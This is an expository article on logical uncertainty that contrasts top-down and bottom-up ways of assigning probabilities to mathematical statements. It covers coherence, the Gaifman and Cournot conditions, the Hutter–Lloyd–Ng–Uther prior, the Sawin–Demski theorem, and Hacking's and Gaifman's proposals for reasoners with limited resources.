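# Top-down and bottom-up ways of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements

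## What it means to give a mathematical statement a probability

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already accepts. Someone can know the definition of π and have a program that computes its digits, but still not know the digit in decimal place 10^100, because nobody has the computing power to get that far. Philosophers, mathematicians and AI researchers have proposed several ways for such a person to assign probabilities to the possible answers. Top-down approaches fix the properties that the whole assignment of probabilities should have, then look for an assignment that has them. Bottom-up approaches start from a reasoner who knows a limited number of facts about particular sentences, then work out what that reasoner should believe.

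Most people would give each of the ten possible values of an unknown digit of π a probability of about 1/10. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that this is odd. The digit is fixed, and no random process picks it. The 1/10 doesn't rest on a theorem either. When Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that π is normal in base 10, which would imply that each digit turns up a tenth of the time in the long run. Even a proof of normality would describe the expansion as a whole and would not determine this particular digit.

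The 1/10 makes sense as a description of what the person knows. Nothing they know favours 7 over 3, and each value turns up about equally often among the digits computed so far. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) point out in *Logical Induction* that we would distrust the methods of a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that a distant digit was a 9.

The probability given to a mathematical statement can change through thought alone, unlike the probability that an unseen coin landed heads. For a whole number N close to 10^100, Yuan's initial guess for the probability that N is prime is 1/ln N, or about 1 in 230, based on the prime number theorem. Noticing that N is odd doubles this to 1 in 115, and finding that 3 does not divide N raises it to about 1 in 77.

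### Sentences, proofs and models

A *sentence* is a formula in a formal language with no variable left open. "Every x is even or odd" is a sentence, but "x is even" is not, because its truth depends on x. A *theory* is a set of sentences used as axioms. The usual theory in this literature is Peano arithmetic (PA), whose axioms describe the whole numbers under addition and multiplication. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a machine can check it. The last line of a proof is called a *theorem*.

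A *model* of a theory is a collection of objects, together with a meaning for each symbol, that makes all the axioms true. The ordinary whole numbers are the standard model of PA. PA also has non-standard models, which contain the ordinary numbers and extra objects larger than all of them. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a sentence has a proof in a theory exactly when it is true in every model of that theory. If PA is consistent, some sentences, such as "PA is consistent", have neither a proof nor a refutation in PA, so each of them is true in some models and false in others.

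### Coherence

An assignment P of probabilities to sentences is *coherent* with a theory if it gives provably equivalent sentences the same value and obeys two further rules:

- P(φ) = 1 for every theorem φ, and P(φ) = 0 for every contradiction, meaning a sentence that the theory refutes.
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), for any sentences φ and ψ.

Other familiar rules follow. If φ is a theorem, the second rule becomes P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1. A consequence is also at least as probable as its premise. If φ provably implies ψ, then "φ and not ψ" is a contradiction with probability 0, so P(φ) = P(φ and ψ), which cannot exceed P(ψ).

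P is coherent with a theory exactly when some probability measure over the theory's models makes each P(φ) the chance that φ is true in a randomly drawn model. Yuan credits this theorem to the logician Haim Gaifman. It is easy to show that any P defined by such a measure is coherent, because theorems are true in every model, and a model that makes φ true makes exactly one of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" true.

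For the other direction, we list all the sentences and decide them one by one, flipping a biased coin for each. We accept the first sentence, φ₁, with probability P(φ₁), and otherwise accept its negation. We decide each later sentence the same way, using its conditional probability given the choices so far. Contradictions have probability 0, so with probability 1 the choices never conflict and together form a complete consistent theory, which has a model. Using conditional probabilities ensures that each sentence is accepted with exactly its original probability.

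Suppose P puts weight 0.9 on a model in which "PA is consistent" is true and 0.1 on one in which it is false. Then that sentence has probability 0.9, and every theorem of PA still has probability 1. The uncertainty left in a coherent assignment is about which model is right.

### Why coherence describes an end state

This is no help with π. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, give the reason, which takes only a few steps:

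1. Suppose a program halts and outputs x. The run is a finite series of machine states, each of which follows from the last by a fixed rule.
2. PA can encode those states as numbers and verify every transition.
3. The written-out record of the run therefore supplies a proof that the program outputs x.
4. "The program outputs x" is then a theorem, and a coherent P must give it probability 1. Every other output gets 0.

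The program that computes the digit of π in place 10^100 eventually halts, so a coherent assignment gives the correct digit probability 1 and the other nine probability 0. The sensible answer, 1/10 for each digit, is therefore incoherent.

It also follows that no algorithm can compute a coherent assignment over PA. If one could, we could write a program D that has access to its own code and uses the algorithm to estimate P("D outputs 1") closely enough to show either that the value is above 1/3 or that it is below 2/3. D outputs 0 if the estimate shows that the value is above 1/3, and outputs 1 otherwise. Both outcomes lead to a contradiction. If D outputs 0, coherence requires P("D outputs 1") = 0, but the estimate showed that the value is above 1/3. If D outputs 1, coherence requires a value of 1, but the estimate showed that it is below 2/3.

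*Logical omniscience* is the idealising assumption that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) traces the problem it creates to Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 book on the logic of knowledge. The problem also affects ordinary probability theory. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, and since a consequence is at least as probable as its premise, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues, who give this example in *Logical Induction*, say that people have recognised the difficulty since at least I. J. Good in 1950.

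In a stranger version on the Alignment Forum's page on *logical uncertainty*, a bettor assigns a probability of 1/2 to each parity of the googolth (10^100th) digit of π. One of the two parities is false, and a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. A statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it, so winning the billion seems to have a probability of at least 1/2. The argument goes wrong by using an implication that the bettor can't identify, because to prove that "odd" implies winning the billion, the bettor would first have to refute "odd". A reasoner can avoid this mistake by applying the rule only to implications it has already proved. That still leaves open what probabilities to assign before it has those proofs, which is most of the difficulty of the subject.

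The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes, shows how far coherence is from anything a person could achieve. Yuan and *Logical Induction* both use it as an example of an open conjecture, but Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026 with the help of the AI system Claude (Yates 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). An assignment coherent with any theory strong enough for that proof would have given the hypothesis probability 1 even in 1859, yet mathematicians who were unsure of it before the proof were not being unreasonable.

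An agent that is part of the world it reasons about has a further handicap. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent is smaller than its world, so it cannot hold an accurate, detailed model of that world. They contrast it with a video-game player who can hold the entire game in his head. The player may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows what any given game will do when he presses a given button.

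A limited reasoner could perhaps approach coherence. A *computable approximation* is an algorithm whose successive outputs converge to a given assignment, with no guarantee of how fast. Some coherent assignments have one. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, base theirs on an observation by the logician Solomon Feferman. The procedure goes through a list of all sentences and accepts each one unless the axioms and the sentences accepted so far refute it, in which case it accepts the negation. Giving 1 to every accepted sentence and 0 to every other sentence is coherent, and a weighted average of several such assignments has values in between. A computer cannot confirm that no refutation exists, but it can assume so until it finds one and then revise. Each sentence needs only finitely many revisions.

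Nobody watching the computer could tell whether it would revise the value again. At any finite stage, the current value may be far from the limit, and an observer could not tell whether it is too high or too low. Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings such an assignment is as useless as one that cannot be defined in arithmetic. They compare this kind of assignment with large-sample statistics, where guarantees also hold only in the limit but come with known rates of convergence.

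*Logical Induction* has an example that supports this severe verdict. A reasoner could be certain both that a program outputs 0 on input 7 and that it outputs 1, until it runs the program, and still be coherent in the limit. Convergence alone doesn't constrain a reasoner's beliefs on any particular day.

### Π1 and Π2 sentences

Logicians classify general statements by how much checking they require. A *Π1 sentence* has the form "for all x, a checkable property holds". Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π1 sentence because a finite search can check any particular even number. A false Π1 sentence has a counterexample that a computer can verify. This counterexample refutes the sentence, so every coherent assignment gives it probability 0. A true Π1 sentence need not have a proof. For example, "PA is consistent" is a Π1 sentence, equivalent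 to the claim that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction, and coherence does not determine its probability.

A *Π2 sentence* has the form "for all x there is a y such that a checkable property holds". For example, the twin prime conjecture is that for every x there is a y larger than x such that y and y + 2 are both prime. A finite check cannot confirm even a counterexample, because showing that some x has no suitable y would require ruling out infinitely many candidates. A false Π2 sentence may therefore never be refuted.

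*The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) treats Goldbach's conjecture as unsettled in December 2026, and *A human set a new mathematical record. Then AI came for it* (Mackenzie, 2026) treats the twin prime conjecture as unsettled in September. People want a theory of logical uncertainty to determine how much a new proof should change the probability of a related conjecture. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, for example, Garrabrant and colleagues felt tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture. They ask how large the increase should have been, which the coherence rules do not determine.

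### Entropy

A reasoner who has proved only a little needs some way to fill in the rest, and many proposals use entropy for this. For mutually exclusive possibilities with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, one of which must hold, the *entropy* is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

in bits, where a possibility with probability 0 adds nothing. It measures how much the probabilities leave undecided. Certainty about the digit of π has an entropy of 0. Giving 7 a probability of 1/2 and sharing the rest equally among the other nine digits comes to about 2.58 bits, and giving all ten 1/10 comes to about 3.32, the most that ten possibilities allow.

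The *maximum entropy* rule is to choose the highest-entropy distribution that fits what one knows. With no information about the digit, it gives each digit a probability of 1/10. After a proof that the digit is odd, it gives each odd digit 1/5. The answer depends on how the reasoner divides up the possibilities. Someone who considers only "it is a 7" and "it is not a 7" gets 1/2 for 7, and gets 1/10 only by treating the other nine digits as separate cases.

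### Top-down and bottom-up

Charlie Steiner drew the contrast between the two approaches in 2014 on the forum LessWrong, under the username Manfred. Steiner described a top-down proposal as a complete, simple object that its designers choose for its abstract properties. The example was Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther's *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), which studies probabilities on sentences alongside probabilities on the interpretations that make them true or false. Steiner admitted to knowing little model theory, but took its presence as a sign that a proposal was top-down.

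The main advantage of defining probabilities before looking for an algorithm is that it makes proofs easier. If we define P as a measure over models, it follows immediately that theorems get probability 1, and we can use P in further arguments without asking how to calculate it. Some desirable properties, such as coherence, are also uncomputable, so a designer who requires an algorithm from the start has to give them up.

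Top-down designers can also add useful ingredients without explaining where they come from. The usual one is a *length weight*, a starting weight on each sentence that shrinks as the sentence gets longer. It is typically 2 to the power of minus the sentence's length, so ten extra symbols cut the weight by a factor of 1,024. Steiner saw the practical advantages but asked what information would lead a reasoner to think longer sentences are less likely to be true. The worry is fair, because the negation of a long sentence is about as long as the sentence itself, and one of the two is true.

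A bottom-up proposal begins with an imagined agent in some state of information. In *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, Steiner's earlier attempt at one, the agent is a robot that has ten seconds to name the last digit of the trillionth prime and gets a cookie for a correct answer. The robot cannot compute the digit in time, but a prime that large can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9. A robot that knows this and nothing else relevant should be indifferent among the four digits.

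People who work this way tend to compare their proposals with how humans handle similar problems, and to want something computable from the start. Steiner preferred this approach because its requirements can look like principles of reasoning, such as not favouring one answer over another without information. The resulting proposals have more parts and are harder to prove things about, but they are less likely to include an unjustified global property.

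These labels describe tendencies, and plenty of work falls between them. A bottom-up method can include a rule that covers every sentence under consideration, such as requiring the probabilities of each sentence and its negation to sum to 1. A top-down definition can be restricted to a finite set of sentences and a limited number of checks, and Steiner later argued that under such limits the two approaches look alike. Logical induction is hard to classify because it starts with a condition on an entire sequence of probabilities and ends with an algorithm that meets it.

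## A prior defined by its global properties: Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* starts from the practical question of what probability an automated reasoner should give a sentence when it already has probabilities for a list of others. Marcus Hutter, John Lloyd, Kee Siong Ng and William Uther wrote down the properties a good answer must have, expressed each as a condition on the whole assignment of probabilities, and proved that some assignment meets the conditions. This is one of the clearest examples of top-down work on the subject, because they began with the conditions rather than with an algorithm.

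Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther used higher-order logic, which allows general claims about properties and functions as well as objects. Most of their ideas also apply to simpler logics, and several come from earlier work by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir.

### From wishes to conditions

| Wish | Condition on the probabilities |
|---|---|
| Agree with what the reasoner already knows | Every sentence in the knowledge base keeps the probability that the reasoner gave it |
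| Include ordinary deduction as a limiting case | The assignment is coherent, so certain premises make their consequences certain |
| Allow Bayesian learning | No sentence that could be true starts with probability 0 |
| Let instances confirm general statements | The probability of a general statement is the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer lists of its instances |

The ban on starting at 0 matters because a Bayesian who gives a sentence probability 0 can never raise it in response to evidence. If P(φ) = 0, then "φ and E" also has probability 0 for any evidence E, and so does φ given E. Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther name their condition after Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held in 1843 that an event of probability zero, singled out in advance, will not happen. Anything possible therefore needs a positive probability. The *strong Cournot condition* is that every satisfiable sentence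 (one true in at least one model) has a probability above 0.

The condition on general statements is the *Gaifman condition*, which Gaifman introduced in 1964:

P(for all x, φ(x)) = the limit, as n grows, of P(φ(t₁) and φ(t₂) and … and φ(tₙ))

Here t₁, t₂, … are all the names that the language can form. For whole numbers, the numerals 0, 1, 2, … are enough.

Coherence guarantees half of this. A general statement implies every list of its instances, so its probability cannot exceed the limit of the lists' probabilities, but it can be lower. For example, a model can contain the ordinary numbers and some non-standard ones, with a property B that holds for every object except one non-standard number. An assignment that puts all its weight on this model gives probability 1 to every named instance B(0), B(1), B(2), and so on, but probability 0 to "for all x, B(x)", because the exception has no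 name and so is not among those instances.

A model is *separating* if every general statement that is false in it has a named counterexample. For a language with countably many symbols, an assignment meets the Gaifman condition exactly when it gives probability zero to the set of models that are not separating.

The two conditions can conflict. Suppose the only name in the language is a, and consider the sentence "a has property p, and something lacks property p". A model with two objects can make this sentence true, so the strong Cournot condition requires it to have positive probability. Under the Gaifman condition, the probability that something lacks p must equal the probability that some named thing lacks p. The only named thing is a, which cannot both have and lack p, so the sentence gets probability 0.

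Hutter and colleagues therefore settled for a weaker requirement, the plain *Cournot condition*, under which every sentence that has a separating model gets a positive probability. The condition doesn't guarantee a positive probability for sentences that could be true only because of nameless objects. In arithmetic, with numerals as the only names, one example is the combination of PA's axioms with "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, the combination has models, but in all of them the number that encodes the supposed proof of a contradiction is non-standard. The loss seems acceptable for reasoning about the ordinary numbers.

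### Building the prior

The existence theorem is that, for any language with countably many symbols, some assignment meets both the Gaifman condition and the plain Cournot condition. The proof builds one:

1. List all the sentences that have a separating model, as χ₁, χ₂, χ₃ and so on.
2. For each χᵢ, choose one separating model in which it is true.
3. Give the model chosen for χᵢ a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, …, and they add up to 1. A model chosen more than once collects all the weights that go with it.
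4. Let P(φ) be the total weight of the chosen models in which φ is true.

This P is coherent because it comes from a probability measure over models. It meets the Cournot condition because each χᵢ is true in its own model, which has positive weight. It also meets the Gaifman condition. If a general statement is false in one of the chosen models, some named instance is false there too, so the model is excluded once the list of instances reaches that name. The total weight of the remaining models therefore shrinks towards the weight of those in which the general statement is true.

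Nobody could carry out this recipe, because no algorithm can decide in general which sentences have a separating model, and step 2 requires choosing an infinite object and knowing everything that is true in it. The resulting prior also depends on arbitrary choices of models and of the order of the list. For example, the thousandth sentence on the list is guaranteed a probability of only 1/1,001,000, but it would be guaranteed more if it came earlier.

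The Gaifman and Cournot conditions leave much open, as Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther's treatment of the Monty Hall problem shows. In this puzzle, a prize is behind one of three doors, the host opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick, and the contestant may switch. To get the well-known answer that switching is better, they had to require separately that the prior treat the doors alike and make the contestant's choice independent of the prize's location. Neither condition implies this.

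### Updating by minimum relative entropy

Once a prior P is in place, the reasoner has to combine it with what it knows. Suppose it wants to give particular probabilities to the sentences φ₁ to φₙ. Usually many coherent assignments would do, and the authors choose the one that departs least from the prior. They measure the departure of a new assignment Q from P by *relative entropy*:

D(Q, P) = the sum, over all ψ, of Q(ψ) log₂(Q(ψ)/P(ψ))

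Each ψ is one of the 2ⁿ ways of declaring φ₁ to φₙ true or false. The relative entropy between Q and P on the whole language is the limit as the list of sentences grows. It is 0 if Q and P agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Minimising relative entropy is the same as maximising entropy when there are finitely many possibilities and the prior treats them equally. The method needs a prior because there is no neutral starting point of that kind for infinitely many sentences.

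The update is easy to do by hand for a single sentence. Suppose the prior gives φ a probability of 0.5, and the reasoner wants to raise it to 0.8. The update multiplies the weight of every model by 1.6 if φ is true in it and by 0.4 if φ is false. If another sentence χ had a probability of 0.9 given φ and 0.3 given not φ, its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The relative entropy of the change is about 0.28 bits. The probability of χ given φ is still 0.9, because the reasoner has learned nothing that bears on it.

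With several sentences, each φᵢ has its own multiplier. The update multiplies the weight of each combination of truth values by the multipliers of the sentences that are true in it, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. The prior's proportions within each combination don't change, so the update preserves the Gaifman condition.

Sometimes no assignment fits the chosen probabilities. For example, none can give φ a probability of 0.7 and one of its consequences a probability of 0.5. In general, an assignment fits if and only if a total probability of 1 can be divided among the 2ⁿ combinations so that those with no model get 0 and, for each φᵢ, those in which φᵢ is true add up to its chosen probability. To meet the Gaifman condition as well, combinations with no separating model must also get 0. The arithmetic is straightforward, but again no algorithm can determine in general which combinations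 have a model.

If the reasoner is certain of φ₁ to φₙ, the combination in which they are all true gets all the weight. The update then reduces to ordinary conditioning, Q(φ) = P(φ given φ₁ and … and φₙ). Anything that follows from these sentences gets probability 1, and anything that contradicts them gets probability 0. Deduction is therefore a special case of the method, which was one of the requirements on the wish list.

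### Confirming that all ravens are black

The paper's main example is an old problem in the philosophy of science. Someone has seen n ravens, all black, and wonders whether all ravens are black. Write B(i) for "raven i is black". Since the general statement implies each of its instances, the rule for conditional probability gives

P(all ravens are black, given B(1) and … and B(n)) = P(all ravens are black) / P(B(1) and … and B(n))

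As n grows, the denominator falls towards a limit, which is P(all ravens are black) by the Gaifman condition. This limit is above 0 by the Cournot condition, so the ratio tends to 1.

Suppose a prior gives 1% to "all ravens are black" and 99% to the hypothesis that each raven's colour is an independent coin flip. The probability that all ravens are black is then about 24% after five black ravens, about 91% after ten, and more than 99.9% after twenty. Suppose instead that one of the 99 percentage points goes to a model in which every named raven is black but a nameless one is white. This prior fails the Gaifman condition, and because the evidence never counts against the added model, the probability that all ravens are black approaches only 1/2.

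Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther also proved a converse. Suppose an assignment can confirm every general statement that has a separating model, meaning that enough instances push the statement's probability towards 1. Then the assignment must meet both the Gaifman and the Cournot conditions. The two conditions together are therefore necessary and sufficient for this kind of learning.

A more obvious prior would stop the reasoner from learning from the ravens it sees. Suppose the reasoner considers only sentences about individual ravens and treats all colour patterns alike, so that each of the 2ⁿ patterns for n ravens has probability 2⁻ⁿ. However many black ravens it sees, it gives the next one probability 1/2 of being black. It also always gives "all ravens are black" probability 0, so it is certain that a non-black raven exists.

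This is a strong argument for working top-down. Treating the patterns equally, which follows from maximum entropy when nothing is known, seems harmless with three ravens and does damage only when there are infinitely many. Hutter and colleagues report that there seem to be no simple local rules for setting the probabilities that would let a reasoner confirm every general statement. They conclude that a prior has to take general statements into account from the start, even if its user only wants to predict the next raven.

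The guarantee holds only in the limit and gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to work out how sure an observer should be after a hundred ravens. It also depends on the choice of language. Many logics have a description operator, which forms names such as "the number that lacks B". That operator gives the non-standard exception in the earlier example a name, which makes the model separating for numbers. The prior may then have to give that model some weight, and confirmation from the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, … can fail. Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther knew of no way to repair this, so they left the operator out of their logic.

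### What the prior believes about arithmetic

Ravens differ from numbers in a way that matters here. Logic does not fix the colour of a raven, but PA does settle whether 10 is the sum of two primes. Suppose a reasoner conditions a Gaifman prior on the axioms of arithmetic, with numerals as the only names for numbers. Then, step by step:

1. Take a true Π1 sentence, "for all x, φ(x)". PA proves every instance by direct calculation, so every finite list of instances has probability 1. By the Gaifman condition the sentence itself has probability 1.
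2. Take a true Π2 sentence, "for all x there is a y such that φ(x, y)". For each particular x some y works, and PA proves this by checking that y. Every instance has probability 1, and so does the whole sentence.
3. The same reasoning applies to sentences with any number of alternations between "for all" and "there is".

The conditioned prior therefore gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood, including those that PA cannot settle. For example, it gives "PA is consistent" probability 1 if that sentence is true, although coherence alone does not fix its probability. This prior cannot describe a reasoner who is unsure about Goldbach's conjecture, because it gives the conjecture probability 1 or 0 before any instance is checked. Evidence from the world can still change probabilities gradually, as in the raven example, but calculation cannot change the probabilities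 of arithmetical sentences, because the prior in effect already includes the results.

### The Sawin–Demski theorem

Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved that no algorithm can converge to this prior. They obtained the result at a July 2013 workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organisation, and MIRI announced the write-up in *New report* (2014).

The theorem concerns probabilities that a computer can generate in successive rounds. Suppose they converge to 1 on true Π1 sentences, as one might expect of a rational agent that sees more and more instances hold, and also have some plausible coherence properties. Then there are short, true Π2 sentences whose limiting probabilities are arbitrarily low.

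A self-referential sentence shows how this can happen. Suppose a program produces successive assignments P₁, P₂, P₃, … that converge to an assignment that is coherent over PA and gives every true Π1 sentence probability 1. Let G be the sentence "for every m there is an n > m such that Pₙ(G) < 1/100". A computer can calculate each Pₙ(G), so G is a Π2 sentence.

Suppose G were false. Then for some m, Pₙ(G) would be at least 1/100 for all n larger than m, and so would the limit. The sentence "for all n larger than m, Pₙ(G) is at least 1/100" would be a true Π1 sentence, with a limiting probability of 1. Since it contradicts G, coherence would require G's limit to be 0, but the limit cannot be both 0 and at least 1/100. G must therefore be true. Then Pₙ(G) is below 1/100 for infinitely many n, and since the values converge, the limit is at most 1/100. Any other positive threshold would also work.

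The prior of Hutter and colleagues, conditioned on arithmetic, gives probability 1 to all true Π1 and Π2 sentences. No computable sequence can converge to it, because the sequence would end up near 0 on some true Π2 sentence. The prior cannot be approximated before conditioning either. Higher-order logic can state the axioms of arithmetic in one sentence, and conditioning on one sentence only requires dividing one probability by another, so an approximation of the original prior would yield an approximation of the conditioned one.

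This is worse than the slow convergence that Mercier and colleagues complained of. Coherence alone allows a computable approximation, and *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits Demski with another coherent assignment of that kind, from 2012. The trouble comes from also requiring the right answer on general statements. Still, the theorem shows only that some true Π2 sentences do badly. G is an artificial sentence about the program's own output, and the argument doesn't show that a well-designed program would go wrong on the twin prime conjecture.

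### Can an uncomputable ideal guide anyone?

Hutter, Lloyd, Ng and Uther knew that the prior in their 2012 paper was uncomputable. They described the agent that would use it as fictitious and left practical approximation as the main challenge for later work. They suggested calculating the prior only for the sentences currently of interest, to a chosen accuracy, and extending the calculation as new sentences came up. This requires a method for telling which sentences have separating models. They hoped that even an incomplete method might be useful, and it might be for particular families of sentences. The Sawin–Demski theorem implies that no such scheme can converge to the right values for every sentence.

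Philosophers have a more general defence of unattainable ideals. In *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, Lopez-Wild discusses a version from Jennifer Carr, who argued in 2022 that theories of rationality for limited agents have to decide which limitations count as excuses. Most such theories excuse a small memory or slow processing, but not implicit bias or a habit of inferring causes from correlations. Carr thinks this division is merely conventional, and that an ideal theory doesn't need it because it applies to everyone. David Thorstad replied in 2024 that the line can be drawn on principle at the fixed architecture of the agent's mind, which includes the capacity of a person's working memory but not the beliefs currently held in it.

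The 2012 prior gives Carr's side a concrete example. People can learn from it, without computing it, that the coin-flip prior for ravens is defective and that a reasoner who gives a general statement probability 0 can never learn it. An ideal can thus be useful as a source of tests. But this prior cannot serve as a target to approach with more and more computing power, which is how people often justify ideals of this kind.

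Lopez-Wild objects that a purely ideal theory puts a careful planner and someone who consults horoscopes in the same class, since both fall short of it, and that neither can learn from it how to improve. Lopez-Wild instead proposes computability as a constraint on the norms themselves. An agent's beliefs must form a probability function that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can compute. This constraint ignores limits of time and memory, so the standard is the same for every agent. If no computable agent can satisfy a norm, real agents have no obligation to satisfy it, though they may still try. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) also argue that computable probability theory is a suitable framework for modelling realistic Bayesian reasoners.

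Lopez-Wild's main theorem is that every computable probability measure on a countably generated space is countably additive. A probability measure is *finitely additive* if the probability that one of two exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. It is *countably additive* if the same holds for an infinite sequence of exclusive events. A space is countably generated if its events can be built up from a countable collection of events, which is true of almost all the spaces that statisticians use. The abstract says that "on countably generated spaces there are no computable, finitely additive probability measures". "Finitely additive" here means *merely* finitely additive, because every countably additive measure is finitely additive too.

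A fair lottery over all the whole numbers illustrates this. Bruno de Finetti thought such a lottery made sense and took it as a reason to reject countable additivity. Each number has probability 0, since any positive value repeated infinitely often would add up to more than 1, yet the probability that some number wins is 1. Suppose a program has to estimate the probability that the winner is in a set A. At any moment, it has read only finitely many facts about which numbers are in A. Those facts are compatible both with A being finite, which would make the probability 0, and with A containing all but finitely many numbers, which would make it 1. The program can therefore never safely commit to an estimate.

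The theorem does not support the Gaifman condition, although both equate something infinite with a limit of finite things. Every coherent assignment on a countable language corresponds to a countably additive measure over models, whether or not it meets the Gaifman condition. Countable additivity fixes the probability that φ holds of every *named* number. "For all x, φ(x)" can have a lower probability, because it also covers any nameless numbers in a non-standard model.

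Lopez-Wild's standard of computability is also stricter than having a computable approximation. The program must give estimates with a known margin of error and may never retract any output. No algorithm can compute even a coherent assignment over PA to that standard, as we saw with the self-referential program D. If norms apply only to agents who can satisfy them, real agents have no obligation to be coherent about arithmetic either, and we have to ask which weaker rules they can follow.

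## Belief limited to a small set of sentences: Hacking and Gaifman

Leonard Savage helped found the modern theory of *personal probability*, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief that guide choices such as bets. In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability*, Savage (1967) objected that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking or whether that would lead to paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate".

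Ian Hacking replied the same year, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, that the theory can make this allowance. In his proposal, a person's probabilities must respect only the logical relations that the person has recognised, so a theorem need not have probability 1 until the person realises that it is a theorem.

### What the person has ruled out

A common argument for coherence, the *Dutch book* argument, is that anyone whose probabilities break the rules will accept a set of bets that together lose money however things turn out. The argument depends on which outcomes count as possible. Only one digit can stand in a given place of π, so a person who gives each digit probability 1/10 will sell, for 10 cents, a bet that pays $1 if the correct digit is the one named, and is certain to lose. But that person has not ruled out any of the ten digits, so only someone who knows the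 answer can see that the loss is certain. Hacking counts every case that the person has not yet ruled out as possible, and calls these cases *personally possible*.

In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) works out what this permits. Suppose there are three sentences, A, B and C, where C is "A or B", though the person may not have noticed.

| What the person has recognised | Cases left | Permitted probabilities |
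|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | Any |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | P(C) is at least P(A), at least P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| C is "A or B", and A and B cannot both be true | 3 | P(C) = P(A) + P(B) |

At first the person may give A a probability of 0.9 and C only 0.2, although A implies C. They may no longer do this once they see how C is built.

Learning a logical fact can rule out cases that a person had considered possible. Suppose someone who knows that C is "A or B" gives A probability 1/4, B 2/3 and C 3/4. These values imply a probability of 2/12 that A and B are both true, 1/12 that only A is, 6/12 that only B is and 3/12 that neither is. If a truth table then shows that A and B are incompatible, the person drops the first case and rescales the others to sum to 1. A now has probability 1/10, B 6/10 and C 7/10. Pettigrew proves that anyone who plans to update differently is vulnerable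 to a set of bets, some placed before the discovery and some after, that loses money in every case.

Often the starting probabilities don't determine the weights. Suppose A, B and C each have probability 1/2, and the person has noticed no connection between them. If half the weight is on all three being true and half on all three being false, C stays at 1/2 when the person learns that C is equivalent to "A or B". If the weight is spread evenly over all eight cases, C rises to 3/4. Hacking's rule allows both. It also allows a person who hasn't ruled out any value for a digit of π to be 99% sure that the digit is 7, so it doesn't explain why 1/10 is the sensible answer.

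Under this proposal, a person who never thinks about logic never breaks a rule, but may still have good reason to think about it. Pettigrew, following Hacking, argues for this using a theorem of I. J. Good's. The theorem says that a person should expect free information to make a later decision no worse on average, and better if the information might change the decision. Suppose someone wins $10 for naming a digit of π correctly. A guess is worth $1 on average and the computed digit is worth $10, so computing the digit is worthwhile if it costs less than $9. This is the allowance that Savage wanted. The argument also implies that a being who could think without effort should know all of logic. But working out whether a computation is worthwhile takes effort too, and in harder cases it could take more than the computation itself.

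### Gaifman's limited sets

Hacking places no restriction on which logical relations a person may have missed. Haim Gaifman does, in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). (The Gaifman condition, from forty years earlier, is a different idea about general statements and their instances.) Gaifman's reasoner assigns probabilities to a limited set of sentences, its *pool*, and has to respect only the logical relations it can establish by proofs whose lines all belong to the pool.

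For example, suppose the pool contains these three sentences, and the reasoner accepts the last one:

- "91 is prime."
- "7 divides 91."
- "If 7 divides 91, then 91 is not prime."

"91 is prime" and "7 divides 91" cannot both be true, so their probabilities may not add up to more than 1. A reasoner may give the first 0.4 and the second 0.1, even though PA refutes "91 is prime", because the obvious refutation uses the line "7 × 13 = 91", which is not in the reasoner's pool of sentences. If the reasoner adds that line and can check multiplications, the pool contains a complete proof that 91 is not prime, and the probability of "91 is prime" has to fall from 0.4 to 0.

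A reasoner can enlarge its pool of sentences or acquire new means of proof, such as another rule of inference. If no new proof conflicts with its old probabilities, it can keep them and only needs values for the new sentences. Otherwise some old values must change, although they were coherent before. Gaifman emphasised that subjective probabilities change with context in this way.

Limiting the proofs a reasoner can use matters as much as limiting the facts it is given. The LessWrong post *A Limited But Better Than Nothing Way To Assign Probabilities to Statements* proposes giving a reasoner a few facts about primes, withholding the axioms of arithmetic, and filling in the rest by maximum entropy. The reasoner would still use "and", "or" and "not" perfectly. In the comments, the post's author conceded that this is too much to ask, because the reasoner would have to know whether any formula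 built from these words, however long, can be true. That problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for it. Gaifman's reasoner avoids the difficulty because it may be unsure of a logical truth whose proof requires sentences outside the pool.

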